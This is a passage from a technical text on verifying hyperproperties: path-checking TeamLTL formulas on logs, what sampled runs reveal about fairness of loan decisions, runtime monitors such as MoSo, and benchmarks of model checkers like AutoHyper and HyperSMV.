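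The 41-state graph is small because its states don't record earlier answers. If a network's decision depends on all 20 answers, the states must record whatever the network uses, and the graph may become almost as large as the tree. The Markov chain that Gross and colleagues build for a language model has the same problem. Each state is the whole text so far, so the chain is tree-shaped, which puts it in the lower-complexity column but makes it enormous.

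### Path checking, line by line

An auditor who has only a log can still check the recorded runs. Krebs and colleagues' path-checking algorithm is one short procedure that calls itself on smaller and smaller formulas. As an example, let the log be the biased model:

t₁ = {g,h}∅∅…

t₂ = {g}∅∅…

t₃ = {h}{a}{a}…

t₄ = ∅∅∅…

The algorithm stores each trace as a beginning and a loop, so t₃ is the pair ({h}, {a}). Let the formula be ¬h ∨ F a, which means that all high earners have a loan at some common step.

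1. *The line for ∨.* The procedure goes through all 16 subsets of the log. For each subset, it calls itself to check ¬h on the subset and F a on the remaining traces. One success is enough.
2. *The line for ¬p.* To check ¬h, it looks at the first step of each trace in the subset. Any subset with t₁ or t₃ fails. This leaves ∅, {t₂}, {t₄} and {t₂, t₄}.
3. *The line for U.* F a is short for ⊤ U a, so the procedure deletes the first k steps of the remaining traces and checks a, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It can stop at the length of the longest beginning plus the least common multiple of the loop lengths, because the traces repeat from then on. Here the limit is 1 + 1 = 2.
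4. *The line for p.* For the subset {t₂, t₄}, the remaining traces are t₁ and t₃. At k = 0, neither lists a. At k = 1 and k = 2, t₃ lists a but t₁ does not, so F a is false. The other three subsets also leave t₁ among the remaining traces, so they fail too.

No subset works, so the procedure returns "false". In the income model, t₁ is instead {g,h}{a}{a}…, so a is true of both high earners at k = 1, and the procedure returns "true".

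The remaining lines are similar. For ∧, both calls must succeed on the same traces. For X, the procedure deletes one step, and for R, it uses the same range of k as for U.

Extending the algorithm to the full logic takes only a few changes. For ⩖, the procedure checks both sides on the whole list and succeeds if at least one of them does. For ~, it checks the formula that follows and reverses the result. For an atom such as dep(h; X a), it evaluates h and X a on each trace separately and then compares the results. Here the comparison shows that t₁ and t₃ conflict.

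The line for ∨ also has to allow overlapping parts. The formula ~¬h ∨ ~¬g requires a part in which some trace has h and a part in which some trace has g. A log that contains only t₁ satisfies it, but only if t₁ goes into both parts.

Path checking stays in PSPACE even with these additions because the procedure needs to store only one list and its current position for each level of the formula. The number of splits can still make the procedure slow.

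A practical checker can often avoid trying them all. Consider again

G dep(i₁, i₂; o) ∨ G dep(i₂, i₃; o)

for which no model-checking algorithm is known. On a finite log, give each run a Boolean variable that is true if the run goes into the left part. If two runs conflict on the left, at least one of their variables must be false. If they conflict on the right, at least one must be true. Every condition involves just two variables, so this is an instance of 2-SAT, a problem with fast algorithms. A log of 200 runs has 19,900 pairs and therefore at most 39,800 conditions.

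### What a sample shows about unseen runs

If a downward closed formula is false of a log, it is false of the system, because the log is a subteam of the system's traces. If the formula is true of the log, that shows only that the recorded runs don't violate it.

A system can even pass because the data contain no two applicants who could reveal a violation. Suppose an auditor checks dependency fairness on 200 applicants, each with 20 yes-or-no features besides the protected one. If all combinations are equally likely, the chance that at least one pair agrees on all 20 features is about 2%. Without such a pair, the dependence atom is true however the bank made its decisions. The auditor would need about 1,450 applicants to expect one pair. It is more efficient to construct the pairs by resubmitting each application with only the protected attribute changed.

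Inclusion atoms behave differently. A run that has its counterpart in the log will always have it, but the next run may arrive without one. A run without a counterpart may get one later. The table compares samples with abstractions that contain all the system's runs:

| Formula | Sample passes | Sample fails | Abstraction passes | Abstraction fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward closed, such as dep(h; X a) | Open | System fails | System passes | Open |
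| Its negation, such as ~dep(h; X a) | System passes | Open | Open | System fails |
| Inclusion atom | Open | Open | Open | Open |

This assumes that the logged runs have ended. If an application is still pending, repeating its last step forever would turn it into a refusal, and F a could fail even though a might still occur. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) describes two ways the bounded checker HyperQB can treat an unfinished run. If a has not occurred yet, the pessimistic reading counts F a as false and the optimistic reading counts it as true. The choice of reading does not affect a dependence atom on the first two steps once both steps are in the log.

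### Monitors

A *monitor* checks runs as they arrive. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) presents MoSo, a monitor for formulas that quantify over sets of finite traces. After each new trace, MoSo checks the formula on all the traces so far. It reports a violation only if it can show that further traces cannot repair it, and success only if further traces cannot undo it. The condition for violations is the same as downward closure.

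MoSo derives this information from the structure of the formula. For example, if a formula's violations are permanent, adding "for all traces" in front gives a formula whose violations are also permanent. "For some trace" does the same for successes, and "not" turns permanent violations into permanent successes and vice versa. These rules can miss some cases, and no algorithm can decide for every formula whether monitoring it could ever lead to a final verdict.

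In one test, MoSo checked for a violation of common knowledge between the sender and receiver of a message. It took 0.51 seconds for 35 traces of length 20, 18.4 seconds for 95 traces of length 50, and 231 seconds for 155 traces of length 80. Another test used a puzzle in which children reason about who has mud on their forehead. MoSo took 0.4 seconds for nine children when the formula used a least fixed point. When the formula instead quantified over arbitrary sets, it took 1.1 seconds for three children and more than a minute for four. A TeamLTL monitor that tried every split would slow down in the same way.

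Monitoring a condition on pairs, such as robustness or individual fairness, requires no sets. The simplest monitor compares each new decision with all the earlier ones, which takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons for a million decisions. For dep(h; X a), the monitor only has to store the first answer for each income and compare later answers with it. If inputs only have to be close, the monitor can use the two shifted grids from earlier and compare a new applicant only with previous ones in the same two cells. Clemont, a tool that Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues presented in 2025, likewise searches for earlier inputs within a fixed distance. An alarm is conclusive if the model is supposed to stay the same, but if the bank retrained it between the two decisions, the alarm may only reflect the change.

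### Existing checkers

There seems to be no implemented checker for TeamLTL. Krebs and colleagues' overview of later work on the logic contains complexity results and translations but no tool. HyperLTL has several, and Macedo and Pacheco describe the main ones:

- MCHyper handles formulas with only one kind of quantifier by combining copies of the system. For other formulas, the user has to say how to choose the existential traces.
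- AutoHyper translates the system and the formula into automata. It handles any order of quantifiers, including the quantifiers over atomic statements in HyperQPTL.
- HyperQB examines runs up to a fixed length and passes the problem to a solver for quantified Boolean formulas. It can fail to reach a conclusion, and it reports violations as the solver's raw output.

AutoHyper took at most 4 seconds to give a verdict on each of 15 standard benchmarks. HyperQB reached a conclusion on eight of them. The largest benchmark compared a system of 4,914 states with one of 548.

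Macedo and Pacheco's own tools, HyperPardinus and HyperSMV, let the user describe a system in the more readable language Alloy. One example is a system for reviewing articles, in which a reviewer should learn nothing about articles assigned only to others. With two articles and an editor who always follows the most favourable review, the times on a laptop were:

| Requirement | Reviewers | AutoHyper | HyperSMV |
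|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | 2 | 1.7 s | 1.2 s |
| Non-interference | 3 | 65.0 s | 61.7 s |
| Generalised non-interference | 2 | No verdict in 200 s | 4.8 s |
| Generalised non-interference | 3 | No verdict in 200 s | No verdict in 200 s |

Adding one more reviewer makes HyperSMV about fifty times slower on the first check and unable to complete the second. Finding a violation can be easier than proving that there is none. HyperSMV's bounded search found a known bug in a concurrent queue in 19.3 seconds, but it could not verify the corrected version within the limit.

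Beutner and Finkbeiner's HyMCA compares runs that advance at different speeds by letting one run wait for the other. It treats the check as a game in which one player extends the runs and the other tries to keep them aligned. If the second player has a winning strategy, the requirement holds. If not, the result is generally inconclusive, but for an asynchronous form of observational determinism it proves a violation.

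HyMCA found a leak in a system with 2,821 states in 114 seconds, while HyperQB timed out after five minutes. Checking time still grows with the size of the data. On a small program in which one branch takes an extra internal step, it rose from 0.33 seconds with 2-bit variables to 109 seconds with 8-bit variables.

To check a TeamLTL formula today, one can translate it by hand. A 2-coherent formula becomes a HyperLTL sentence with two universal quantifiers, which MCHyper and AutoHyper accept. A left-flat formula becomes a HyperQPTL sentence, so AutoHyper should be able to check even F p, which HyperLTL cannot express. FOLHyper, another tool by Beutner and Finkbeiner, tests whether one HyperLTL formula implies another, so it can help compare two people's translations of the same requirement. For a log, implementing the path-checking procedure directly is probably simpler.
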